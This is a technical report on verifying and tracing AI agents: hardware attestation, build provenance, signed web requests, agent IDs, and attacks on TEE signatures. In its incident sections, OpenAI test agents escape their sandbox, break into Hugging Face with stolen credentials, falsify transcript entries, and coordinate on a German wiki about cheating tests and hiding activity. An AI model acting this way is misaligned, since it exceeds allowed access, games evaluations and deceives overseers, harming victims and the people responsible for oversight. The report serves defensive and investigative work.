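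Measurement begins when the machine is switched on. Each piece of startup software computes the digest of the next piece before running it, from the firmware up to the operating system. The digests go to a security chip, usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which combines each one with the value already in a register:

new value = SHA-256(old value followed by new digest)

The final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded. Malware that loads third can add digests after its own, but it can't remove its own digest without restarting the machine.

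The platform then sends a *nonce*, a random number it has not used before. The chip signs the nonce and the register values together, using a key that is supposed to stay inside the chip, and the machine returns the signed report.

The verifier checks the signature against certificates from the hardware's manufacturer. It also checks the nonce, because otherwise a machine that passed last week could resend that report. It then compares the measurements with *reference values*, which are those an approved machine would have. If all three checks pass, the platform can trust the server with secrets such as the key to a customer's data.

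Sokolov tried these checks with a simulated TPM. The verifier accepted a fresh report with the expected values, flagged a report showing that a stand-in for the AI model had changed, and rejected an old report sent in response to a new nonce. The test demonstrates the logic of the procedure but not the security of any real chip.

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a hardware-protected area whose contents the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. With a TEE, the processor itself signs the report. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine this way, which is then called a *confidential virtual machine*. Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and some Nvidia GPUs have a similar mode and sign their own reports.

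A genuine report can still come from the wrong machine, since an operator could present an approved server's report as another server's. A draft by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE and two security companies, *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), addresses this problem. It requires the report to include a value tied to the key that secures the connection. This no longer works if a load balancer or content delivery network decrypts the traffic on the way, and the draft acknowledges that most real deployments have such an intermediary.

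### Reference values from build records

An attestation report may show that a server loaded a file with a certain digest, but the digest alone does not show what the file is. Build provenance connects the digest to a vendor, a repository and a commit. In the MITRE framework, one component collects vendors' signatures and lists of software parts and turns them into reference values, and another compares these values with what the machine has loaded.

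The digest in the build record and the digest in the report have to describe the same thing. A container image has a single digest, which can appear in both. Heron's build record covers a compressed package, which installs as a folder of separate files. A verifier that measures those files first has to unpack an approved copy of Heron and compute the digests of its files.

Harnesses written in JavaScript or Python can be hard to identify by measurement. Linux can log the digest of each program as it loads, which extends measurement beyond startup. But a JavaScript harness runs inside another program, such as Node.js, and Spina and colleagues warn that the log may miss scripts that load dynamically. The platform might learn only that the server is running Node.js, as millions of ordinary web servers do. Measuring the whole container image would cover the harness files inside it, but not code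 the agent downloads or writes later.

The weights of a model stored on the same machine can exceed 100 gigabytes, so computing a digest of them at every start would take too long. The framework instead keeps them encrypted in a form that reveals any tampering when the machine decrypts them.

The framework also lets a customer approve its own applications but not override the platform vendor's reference values for the operating system and monitoring software. This stops a customer's rogue administrator from approving a doctored system.

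### Credentials that depend on the result

Operators of the websites and databases that an agent contacts would rather accept a credential than read hardware reports on every request. The agent must be able to get that credential only by passing the check.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a common standard for such credentials. It gives each running program, or workload, a short-lived credential that other services can verify. Software called SPIRE issues and renews these credentials. A company could set SPIRE to do so only if the machine passed its latest attestation. If the machine later failed, SPIRE would stop renewing the workload's credential, and the workload could no longer log in with it once it expired.

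How long a compromised workload can keep a valid identity depends on the credential's lifetime. Spina and colleagues recommend repeating the check every 60 seconds by default and letting credentials last no more than two or three times that interval. A compromised workload could then keep a valid identity for two or three minutes.

However, SPIRE doesn't require hardware evidence. Its built-in checks use information from the platform, such as where the scheduler placed a program. Under the MITRE framework, these checks can't substitute for measurement. A service that receives a SPIFFE credential therefore can't determine anything about the software behind it without knowing the issuer's policy.

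### Hardware built to keep the host out

Confidential computing is designed to protect customers from the company that owns the machine. For example, a hospital can process patient records in a rented confidential virtual machine without having to trust the cloud provider's staff. The same protection makes it harder for a host to find out whether a customer is running an agent.

The MITRE framework lists what each party can see:

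| Evidence | Cloud provider | Customer renting the virtual machine | Operator of the application | End user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Through the connection |
| Virtual machine image | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Container images and their components | No | No | Yes | No |
| Behaviour of running programs | No | No | Yes | No |
| Overall verdict | No | Signed result | Signed result | Through the connection or a status query |

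The provider can confirm that its hardware is genuine and its firmware up to date. It can't see the customer's software, and in this scheme it doesn't receive the result of verifying that software either. Spina and colleagues call this "the entire point of confidential computing". The same protection would cover a hospital's database and an unwanted agent, including one that held its own keys inside the TEE.

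The provider still has its billing records, can see how much data goes where, and can switch the machine off. Confidential computing protects secrecy and integrity, and the framework explicitly excludes availability.

A customer could agree to be measured for the provider's benefit. The framework doesn't propose this, but its design would suit such an arrangement, because the verifier can work inside the protected area and send out only a signed result. The provider could learn that the machine runs an approved harness without seeing any prompts or files. It might require this for some services, such as access to scarce GPUs. But a customer with something to hide could rent from another company, or show the provider one machine that passes and run the unwanted agent elsewhere.

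### Omega: attesting agents to their users

Research on attested agents has mostly focused on protecting the customer. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system designed on the assumption that the cloud operator may be malicious.

Giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine would be slow and wasteful. One took about 18 seconds to start in the team's tests, and an AMD server can hold only about 500. Omega runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine. It gives each agent an area of memory that the others can't read, and uses the processor's privilege levels to protect its own software from all of them. A user first sends a nonce and receives a report on the virtual machine, the GPU and Omega's software. After each task, a second report adds the digests of the agent, its model, its policy, the user's input and the result.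 Omega reuses measurements that haven't changed instead of repeating them for every task.

The team built a prototype of Omega on AMD processors and an Nvidia H100 GPU. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, and storing the results avoids most of this delay on later tasks. The prototype also checks each tool call against a policy that the agent can't change. In tests with malicious instructions planted in the agent's context, between 90% and 100% of attacks succeeded without the policies and none succeeded with them. One of the five kinds of attack failed only because a user had to confirm each action. The team wrote each policy for the attack it was testing, so these results don't indicate how Omega would handle an unforeseen attack.

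The prototype is also incomplete, and no one has yet tested the full design as a working system. It lacks the isolation by privilege level, and the team ran its performance tests without the measured startup process. The team estimated the overhead of the missing isolation from a small benchmark and simulated the results for 10,000 agents on 64 machines. A computer-checked proof covers the attestation protocol, assuming the hardware reports are sound.

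Omega sends its reports to the user. A cloud provider hosting Omega would know no more about the agents running inside it than the MITRE table allows.

### VET: when the model is on another company's machine

Omega runs the model on hardware that it can measure. Most agents instead call a model over the internet, so even a perfect report on the harness's machine doesn't cover the model that chooses the agent's actions. The model company could in principle attest its own servers, but it would have to change its service to do so.

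*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way around the problem that doesn't need the model company's help. It addresses the risk that whoever runs a supposedly autonomous agent might forge its decisions. In VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), a public document describes the agent's components and how to check each one, and every output comes with evidence that those components produced it.

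For a hosted model, the evidence is a *Web Proof*. An independent notary helps set up the encrypted connection between the harness and the model company but cannot read the messages. The notary then signs a commitment to the exchange. The operator can later reveal parts of the exchange, and anyone can check that the model company's server sent them. An alternative with less overhead sends the request through a relay inside a TEE, but the relay sees the messages.

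The team built and measured both. Across five models from three providers, the TEE relay added at most 18% to the response time. A Web Proof added 16% to 77% for the first message of a conversation, but the 32nd message took between 1.9 and 7.9 times as long as a direct call, because the notary had to handle an ever longer transcript. The paper nonetheless describes the overhead as typically below three times the normal response time. The delay would matter little for an agent that makes occasional decisions. The team's demonstration, a trading agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, took 5.8 seconds per decision with Web Proofs for the model and 4.2 seconds with the relay.

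A Web Proof identifies the server that answered, but not the model that ran on it. VET assumes that the model company provides the model it advertises. An operator can also withhold answers it dislikes, and VET can't yet stop an operator from presenting an old proof as new. A website could use these proofs to learn which model service an agent relies on, if the agent's operator were willing to collect and share them.

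### What changes after a correct measurement

An agent's tools can change while its approved harness file stays the same, and a hardware report doesn't necessarily reveal the change. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes an agent that is approved for writing and testing code and then acquires a web browser. A TEE that measured only the program would keep reporting the approved digest.

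Zhou proposes putting a digest of the full tool list into the agent's certificate. At each request, a service would compare the digest with the agent's current tools. If the tools had changed, it would refuse access until a person approved the new list. The list includes a digest of the code for open-source tools, but it can include only a digest of the public description for closed-source ones, so a vendor could change what a closed-source tool does without changing its digest.

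The same reasoning applies to the model and the standing instructions. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested checks on all of these in a simulated group of organisations whose agents send each other requests. Without any defence, the receiving side stopped no attempts to swap an agent's model, and only 27% of attempts to use altered standing instructions failed, usually because the model refused to follow them. With the checks, every attempt of both kinds failed. However, ATI compared the values inside a single program and had no signed hardware reports. The experiment supports checking these things, but it doesn't show how one organisation could get trustworthy measurements from another.

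A host would also have to decide which settings to approve. One of the platform's customers installed the official Heron and told it to scan other companies' servers. If the platform measured the settings file, that customer's digest would differ from the default, but so would the digest of a customer who had asked Heron to write its comments in French. The platform would have to read each file or allow only a few standard configurations, which many customers would find too restrictive.

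A check at startup also cannot cover instructions that arrive later in a web page or an email. The MITRE framework treats prompt injection as outside the scope of infrastructure attestation, and ATI sets it aside as a separate problem.

### AEGIS: attesting behaviour to the host

Approved software can still misbehave, so a host may prefer evidence of what an agent does. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system designed for shared research supercomputers, whose operators want to know if someone has hijacked a scientist's agent. Unlike Omega and VET, AEGIS serves the machine's owner.

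In AEGIS, each agent job begins with a profile of what it may do, including the files it may open, the addresses it may contact, the tools it may run and the amount of data it may send. A user can write the profile, start from a template or have a language model derive it from the task description. A monitor in the operating system records the agent's actions and sends a signed summary to a central verifier every second. If the agent breaks its profile, AEGIS can slow the job, cut off its access to files, suspend it or end it. The verifier also compares agents with each other, since one hijacked agent may leave data in a shared folder for another to send out.

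The team tested the monitor and verifier on one real server. They ran four kinds of attack three times each and detected every one, typically after half a second, because the attacks started midway through a one-second reporting period. By then the agents had typically sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, which is tiny for scientific data but enough for a password. The verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's time. Monitoring made opening and reading files 24% to 28% slower in tests that did nothing else, which the team regards as a worst case.

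The rest of the evaluation used a controlled test program that replayed prepared actions. AEGIS caught all four attacks in these tests, while none of the four alternative defences caught more than two. When the team turned off a set of known attack patterns, which is the default setting, AEGIS missed one of the four. It raised no false alarms over 42 harmless actions. Even if those actions were a random sample of real work, that result would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%, and an agent can take hundreds of actions in a single job. The figures for up to 500 agents also come from the controlled tests.

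AEGIS depends on the quality of the profile, as the team acknowledges. A hijacked agent can do anything that a loose profile permits, and a customer who intends harm could ask for a loose one. AEGIS also depends on a trustworthy operating system, so someone with full control of the machine could falsify its evidence. A supercomputing centre controls the operating system on its own machines, but a company that rents out whole virtual machines usually gives that control to the customer.

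### Attacks on the hardware's signature

All hardware attestation assumes that only genuine, protected hardware can produce a valid signature. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that broke this assumption on current Intel and AMD servers. With equipment that cost less than $1,000, they observed the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its memory and recovered secret keys, including in some cases the attestation keys of fully updated machines.

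Someone with such a key can sign reports for software that isn't in a TEE, and a verifier that follows every step correctly will accept them. The researchers also used stolen keys to undermine Nvidia's GPU protection, so that AI work could appear to run in a confidential environment when it didn't.

TEE.fail requires physical access to the server and administrator control of its software. Intel and AMD responded that these products are not meant to withstand physical attacks, and AMD said it planned no fix. Both companies had taken the same position a few weeks earlier on Battering RAM and WireTap, two physical attacks on servers with an older type of memory.

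The vendors treat software attacks differently. Also in October 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published RMPocalypse, a flaw that let someone in control of a host's management software defeat the memory protection of AMD's confidential virtual machines and forge their attestation. The attack needed no physical access, and AMD released firmware fixes. The hardware report includes the firmware version, so a verifier can reject machines that lack such a fix. The MITRE framework requires a minimum version for this reason.

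The risk that physical attacks pose to a host depends on who has the machine. A cloud provider that checks its own servers faces little risk of these attacks from remote customers, who can't touch the memory. A website is in a weaker position because an agent that contacts it may be running on the agent operator's own computer, which gives the operator the physical access that TEE.fail requires. The site would need further assurance that the machine is in a data centre whose staff it trusts. Neither the MITRE framework nor Omega tries to defend against physical attacks, and the MITRE framework leaves them to the cloud provider's building security.

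### How much of this is in use

Nobody seems to have published a count of agents that run under hardware attestation. Confidential virtual machines are an ordinary commercial product, but sales figures wouldn't show how many of them run agents or whether anyone checks their attestation reports.

The available evidence suggests attested agents are rare. Grigor and colleagues reviewed seven platforms for "autonomous" agents in December 2025. Only one, ElizaOS, had any connection to TEEs, and it was experimental. Four left the agent entirely under its operator's control, and the other two relied on several parties agreeing on a result. In October 2026, Nguyen and Husain examined the public code of several open-source tools for governing agents, including one from Microsoft. Some checked an agent's model or tools within the organisation that ran it, but the researchers found none that let another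 organisation verify the agent's model or tools.

The common formats are unfinished too, which fits policy researchers' view that runtime attestation is still immature. The general architecture and the format for hardware evidence are published standards, but in July 2026 Sokolov still listed the formats for a verifier's results as drafts. MITRE's framework was open for public comment in May, with an open-source version to follow. Until these formats are final, a host that wants to accept attested agents from many vendors will probably have to agree with each vendor on what to measure and how to report it.

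## Recognising and tracing agents from outside

Hardware attestation needs the cooperation of whoever runs the machine. A website usually has no dealings with that operator and receives only requests from a program it can't inspect. A company investigating a break-in may have only its own logs. To recognise an agent or find out who is responsible for it, both have to rely on what the agent sends and on records that other companies hold.

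### Signing web requests

Websites mostly recognise automated visitors by network address or by the label their software sends. Neither is reliable, as Meunier and Major explain in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Anyone can copy a label. An agent on rented servers uses a cloud company's addresses, and little links them to the agent's operator. The operator could buy its own block of addresses, but this is slow and expensive, and the block may already have a bad reputation.

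Their protocol, Web Bot Auth, has the operator sign each request instead. Suppose Example Labs offers a hosted version of Heron that runs on the company's own servers, and this agent visits an online shop:

1. Example Labs creates a pair of keys. It keeps the secret key and publishes the public one in a small file at a fixed address on its website.
2. When Heron requests a page from the shop, it signs the request with the secret key. It sends the signature, a description of what the signature covers and when it expires, and the web address that leads to the public key.
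3. The shop, or a company that handles traffic for it, fetches the key file unless it already has a copy, and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the shop applies its own rules to that web address. It can log, slow down, allow or block everything signed under it.

The shop and Example Labs do not need any earlier contact. Example Labs can also change its keys without losing its identity, because the shop recognises it by its web address rather than its key.

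The shop has to look up the key and the web address together. If it looked up the key alone, a stranger could give Example Labs' address and sign with a different key that the shop had stored, and the shop would attribute the request to Example Labs. Example Labs could neither detect nor stop this. npm made a related mistake when it compared a repository's name but not its permanent ID.

A valid signature may also prove less than the shop expects. It must cover at least the name of the site, so nobody can reuse it on another site. If it covers nothing else, anyone who sees the request can attach the signature to a different request to that site until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours and encourage operators to cover the page address too. The signature does not cover text in the body of a request, such as a product review, unless the agent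 adds a digest of that text.

Web Bot Auth is not yet a finished standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, has a working group for it. Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google wrote the group's first draft of the protocol, dated 1 September 2026. Some software still sends an older form of the web address field, which sites may choose to accept. At the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index that signed its requests.

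### An operator, not a program

A shop that verifies a signature learns that the request came from someone who holds a key published at a particular web address. If the address is on OpenAI's website, the shop can reasonably conclude that OpenAI signed the request. If someone registered the domain yesterday, the shop can only recognise the same party when it returns. An operator can abandon one address and start again under another, and Meunier and Major made no attempt to prevent this. They designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

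Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that a Web Bot Auth signature shows which organisation an agent represents, but not which of the organisation's agents it is. A vendor could sign the requests of a million customers under one web address. If one of those customers misused the agent, the site would know which vendor to complain to, but only the vendor could identify the customer.

The signature also doesn't identify the software. Example Labs can sign for agents on its own servers, but it can't put its secret key in a program that anyone can download, because somebody would extract the key. A customer who runs Heron at home would need to publish a key on a personal domain, and the signature would then identify the customer instead of Example Labs. The customer could alter Heron, or replace it with another harness, and the signatures would still be valid. Build provenance, by contrast, can identify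 official Heron but not the person running it.

### Agent IDs

In a May 2026 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue for a more detailed credential called an *agent ID*. This would be a lasting identifier for one particular agent, which the agent would present to every service it contacts. A service could use the ID to track the agent across visits, and several services could compare their records of it.

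The ID would come with a description of the agent, which could include its developer, its operator, the person who authorised it, the model behind it and its permissions. If one agent starts another, the description should link the two. A registry would issue the IDs, confirm that they are genuine and cancel those of compromised agents.

The report illustrates the idea with an invented hospital whose agent submits insurance claims. The agent's ID names the hospital and a member of staff, and limits the agent to submitting claims. When the agent starts requesting a patient's past records, the insurer notices that this is outside its stated task, blocks it and calls the hospital. The hospital finds that a malicious prompt has hijacked the agent.

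An ID could also carry the digest of the harness and a link to its build record. That would give a website information about the software that it can't get from a Web Bot Auth signature. But the website would have to trust the operator's claim that the agent was running that file. Remote attestation could support the claim in principle, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues consider it far from ready for this use. Existing proposals for agent IDs are better at verifying who issued an ID or operates an agent than anything else in the description. The report therefore recommends that early standards guarantee only a few verified facts and add more later.

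Dozens of incompatible ID formats are under development, and none clearly leads. A service would have to support all of them or be unable to read some IDs. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want to start with critical infrastructure, especially healthcare and finance, where regulators already impose security rules and large institutions could push their suppliers to adopt a common format. They expect adoption to take legal requirements or subsidies. Operators may also resist publishing details that reveal how their business works. Keeping detailed identity records for later investigations may conflict with European privacy law, which requires companies to hold no more personal data than they need.

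### What a missing ID tells a site

Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that once IDs are common, their absence becomes informative. A service could log unidentified agents more closely, limit how fast they send requests, or examine them first when something goes wrong. An invalid ID, or an agent that repeatedly registers for a new one, would also deserve attention.

A missing ID is stronger evidence that an agent is unwanted when more ordinary agents carry IDs, and the same is true of missing provenance. In the index by Staufer and colleagues, 7 of the 30 agents published a stable label and address range. If ordinary agents carried IDs at that rate and unwanted agents never did, a missing ID would multiply the odds that an agent was unwanted by 30/23, or about 1.3. If 90% of ordinary agents carried IDs, it would multiply those odds by 10.

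Even then, the service must know that its visitor is software, because people don't have agent IDs. On an interface built for programs, it can require every caller to present one. On an ordinary web page, an agent using a normal browser may be indistinguishable from a person, which Mittelsteadt and colleagues regard as one of the main limits of their proposal. An agent trying to avoid identification can therefore choose to use a browser.

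They also suggest watching the ratio of identified to unidentified traffic, since a sudden change could indicate an attack by many agents. A service can use this signal without deciding whether any single visitor is suspicious. On a quiet site, though, a count of requests would reveal the same surge.

Attackers can also use valid IDs, which they may steal, forge, or change so often that no service builds up a useful history. A hijacked agent can do serious damage within the permissions it already has, and its activity may look routine until investigators reconstruct the whole sequence. Most agents running on models that attackers host themselves will have no ID.

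### Searching without the operator's help

Some harnesses, including OpenClaw, can run as servers that accept instructions over a network. If the owner leaves such a server open to the internet, an outsider can find it with an internet-wide scan, which contacts public addresses and records any replies. The server's reply may be distinctive enough to identify the product, and sometimes the version.

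A scan of this kind counts exposed installations, not agents. It misses any harness that is behind a firewall or that, like Codex CLI, only makes outbound connections to its model. An installation that answers may be idle, or may be a decoy set up by a security team to attract attackers. The scan reveals the network address but not who owns the installation, which model it uses or what its owner has asked it to do. Build provenance adds little because the scanner receives a reply, not a file whose digest it could check. The reply may include a version number, but the software could be reporting a false one.

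Outsiders can also look for what agents leave behind, such as posts on public websites. This requires no open server, and it led to the discovery of the agents on the German wiki.

### From an event to someone responsible

Suppose a website finds that an agent has damaged its pages. To reach someone who can answer for it, an investigator would ideally establish each of these facts in turn:

| What the investigator needs | Who usually has the evidence | Can build provenance supply it? |
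|---|---|---|
| The event: what happened and when | The affected website | No |
| The network address behind it | The affected website | No |
| The account that was using the address | The cloud or server provider | No |
| The customer who pays for the account | The provider's billing department | No |
| The version of the harness | Whoever has the file or container image | Yes, if the file has a record |
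| The company that runs the model | The harness operator and the model company | No |

A website can establish only what happened and which address it came from. To learn more, it needs help from the hosting provider, which may refuse to discuss a customer without a legal order. Provenance becomes useful only once somebody has the harness file, and by then the provider has probably found the account. Investigators can still use the harness version to work out what the agent was able to do and whether other customers run the same software.

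Provenance could lead directly to a person who had built an altered harness on GitHub. The record would name the repository, and GitHub would know which account owned it. Someone who wanted to stay hidden could avoid this by building the harness on their own computer.

The account leads to a real person only if the server provider has checked who its customer is, so account names and payment details are only as reliable as that check. Banks must already check their customers' identities, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest extending those rules so that banks must also verify the link between an agent and the human responsible for it. Even a thorough check identifies the account's rightful owner, who may not be the person using it. Both of the following cases involved agents from a large, well-known company, and false names had little to do with the difficulty of tracing them.

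### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an intruder had entered part of its systems (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole intrusion.

Hugging Face recognised the agents by their behaviour. Its logs contained more than 17,000 events from the attack, spread across many short-lived computing environments. The company used AI to analyse them and reconstructed the attack in hours, rather than the usual days. It inferred from the pattern that the attacker had probably built on a harness for security research. It did not name an operator and could not tell which model the agents used. It considered both a commercial model with its restrictions bypassed and an open-weight model without restrictions.

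The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some safeguards turned off for the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, they were supposed to have no internet access, but they found a way to connect and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them pass the test.

The two companies connected the break-in to OpenAI's test by comparing evidence. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July an internal alert drew OpenAI's attention to the test. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company, which the report calls Organization 1. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in.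 Its investigators had also found the same Organization 1 account and the name of an OpenAI server.

No single piece of this evidence would have been conclusive. The agents started with user credentials they had found in public, where other attackers could have found them too, and an intruder can send traffic through somebody else's server. Together, the matching credentials, storage account and server name made a coincidence unlikely. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

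An investigator who followed only accounts and network addresses could easily have accused the wrong people. The agents entered Hugging Face with real users' login details, and the Organization 1 account also belonged to a real user. The agents took over a customer's container on Modal, a cloud platform, to relay some of their traffic. Even perfect identity checks at all three companies would have led the investigator to innocent customers.

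Build provenance would not have identified the agents to Hugging Face. The agents' harness ran at OpenAI, so Hugging Face had no copy to check. Even a flawless build record for the Modal customer's container would have described the customer's application, not the intruders who later took it over. Hugging Face did check its own container images and published packages for tampering, which build records are well suited to detecting, and found none.

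Build records might also have protected OpenAI. The agents placed their own image in an OpenAI software cache under the name of a trusted one. The substitute would have had a different digest from the trusted image. If the trusted image had a build record, and OpenAI's systems had required a matching record before running anything under that name, they would have refused the substitute. OpenAI found no sign that any of its systems ran it.

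Web Bot Auth probably wouldn't have helped Hugging Face much either. OpenAI could have signed all the traffic leaving its test environment by the approved route, but these agents left by a route OpenAI had not meant to provide.

OpenAI had much better evidence than its victim but was slow to act on it. On 27 June it traced suspicious network activity to the same series of tests, and staff on duty decided the test did not have to stop. In early July it found and shut down a serious compromise of the server through which the agents were passing messages. It resumed the tests on 7 July.

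METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much more an investigator can learn with the model company's records. METR evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had joined an unauthorised message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

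Those records made it possible to identify individual agents, which nobody outside OpenAI could have done. But they were not perfectly reliable, because the agents had learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained such falsified entries, all on a small scale. The names agents gave themselves also caused confusion. METR first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, and learned only on a later visit that it was an agent's name. An ID assigned by the company, in a log the agents couldn't change, would have avoided both problems.

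This kind of access depends on the company's consent. OpenAI chose the period that the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) quotes the policy researcher Peter Wildeford as saying that these terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. METR said that it stood by its main conclusions and that OpenAI had removed nothing important to them except where the report noted the removal.

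### The agents on a German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language website about programming that anyone can edit. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* describes it as 25 years old and largely inactive. AI agents used it as a message board for about two months from May 2026, exchanging advice on cheating in tests and hiding what they were doing. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent directed the others to a backup.

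The site's moderators could see the unwanted posts, but the public learned of them only on 4 September. The researchers who found them, led by Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety organisation Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, had been searching the internet in late August for signs of unauthorised agents. *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked German website, company reveals*, a Reuters report carried in The Jerusalem Post, sets out their evidence. They counted more than 15,000 edits by agents, which they recognised by their superhuman speed and intense focus on the sort of technical question AI companies use in tests. In the posts, the writers also called themselves and each other agents.

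The researchers had several reasons to suspect OpenAI. About half of the users had names such as "OpenAIResearcher". Public server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI employees appeared to have visited the site repeatedly afterwards, and Nolan adds that the posts stopped abruptly after visits linked to OpenAI.

Anyone could have chosen those usernames, and Azure has many other customers. The visits are stronger evidence, because OpenAI's staff had little obvious reason to be interested in an obscure German wiki. Still, the researchers could not identify the customer from the addresses, because that information was in Microsoft's account records, not the wiki's logs. OpenAI established the connection when it confirmed the incident after the Reuters report.

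Investigators then used the posts to find others. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. Within hours of the first report, he was sharing new sites. He belongs to a volunteer group that has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class.

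In *Exclusive-OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* (Reuters, 9 September), Satter and Seetharaman compared the findings of six individuals and groups. Many had searched for identical strings of text or similar usernames. Others had looked for posts about the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. Everyone Reuters spoke to had found more than 10 new sites, including one who had found 18 and Von Arx's group, which had found 23. Reuters couldn't confirm every site.

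The method can find only agents that resemble the ones already known. It would miss a group that used different names or worked on different questions, and a person who copied the agents' phrases could produce a false match. The method is also much better at recognising agents than at tracing them. According to Axios, most of the sites the volunteers found were still not linked to any company, because the posts did not show who was running the agents.

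Build provenance would not have helped with any of this, because the wiki received text rather than software, and even a perfect build record for the harness would have stayed with the operator.

Signed requests might have helped much more in the wiki case than at Hugging Face. The researchers who found the wiki think OpenAI had let these agents read the web but not post on it, and that the agents found ways to post through quirks in old websites. If so, their messages probably went out through the web access OpenAI had given them. If OpenAI had signed every request sent through that access, the forbidden edits would have carried its web address, just as the permitted requests would. The signature might not have covered the text of each edit, but the site's operators would have known in May whom to contact.

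The wiki would still have needed software to record and check the signatures, which is a lot to expect from a neglected hobby site. A company that handles traffic for many sites could record and check signatures for all of them.

A duty to report incidents can also reveal which company is behind an address. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, within 15 days in most cases. According to Nolan, the European Commission confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed by then would not have covered the incident.

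A report to a regulator may not reach the people affected. DseWiki's operator spent hours cleaning up after the agents. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Satter and Seetharaman that OpenAI had not been in touch.

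## Whether the same tools make unattended replication easier

Developers made many of these tools so that software could move between machines without a person checking every step. A container image runs on any compatible machine, an automated workflow can sign a release with nobody present, and a TEE can protect a program's secrets on a computer that someone else controls. An agent could use the same tools for *unattended replication*, setting up more working copies of itself with no person directing it.

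Another copy of an agent needs harness files, a machine, credentials and a model, which may be another file or a service that the agent calls. Someone or something also has to pay for the machine or break into it. Packaging and build tools help only with the files. Any estimate of how much they help has to compare them with the deployment software that companies have long used to copy programs and start machines automatically.

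### What each tool adds

A packaged image makes a copy less likely to fail because something is missing on the new machine. But images are ordinary deployment software, and programs copied themselves long before images were common. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, an expert named O'Reilly points out that malware has been moving copies of itself around for decades. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which forecasts agents able to support and copy themselves, assumes that such agents would use standard deployment tools. None of the main technical obstacles it discusses concerns packaging.

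Reproducible builds add even less to an agent's ability to replicate, and they help the host more than the agent. An agent that has its harness file can copy the file exactly without rebuilding it. If it has only the source code, an ordinary build is usually enough, because a copy doesn't have to match the original bit for bit to run.

Automated signing doesn't make replication easier on most machines, because they also run unsigned programs. It could help on a host that requires signatures, since an agent that controlled a repository and its build workflow could get a valid provenance record without a person's help. The TanStack attacker got genuine records for self-spreading malware in a similar way. A host that accepts records only from listed repositories would still reject one from the agent's own repository.

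Unlike the other tools, TEEs can keep an agent's secrets from the people who would normally control it. Nobody has measured how much any of these tools helps an agent replicate, so the comparison below is a judgement based on what each one does.

| Tool | What it adds for an agent, beyond ordinary deployment software | What the host gets in return |
|---|---|---|
| Packaged images | Almost nothing, since images are ordinary deployment software | A digest to compare with a list of known harnesses |
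| Reproducible builds | Very little, since an agent can copy the finished file | A way to recognise unmodified copies that someone compiled privately |
| Automated signing | A valid signature with no person involved, which matters only where a host checks for one | A public record of the repository, workflow and time |
| TEEs | Keys and data that neither the deployer nor the host is meant to be able to read | Signed evidence of what the machine loaded, if the customer agrees to share it |

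### Keys that only the agent can use

An agent normally works with its operator's credentials, so the operator can change a password, take back money or log in as the agent. A program in a TEE can instead generate its own keys and never release them. This matters most for cryptocurrency, because anyone with a wallet's secret key can spend what is in it, and the payment network doesn't check who they are.

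People have already run agents this way. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes tee_hee_he, an agent whose X account and wallet credentials existed only inside an Intel TEE. No developer could act as the agent during the run, but the design included a timed release that would let the developers recover the credentials later.

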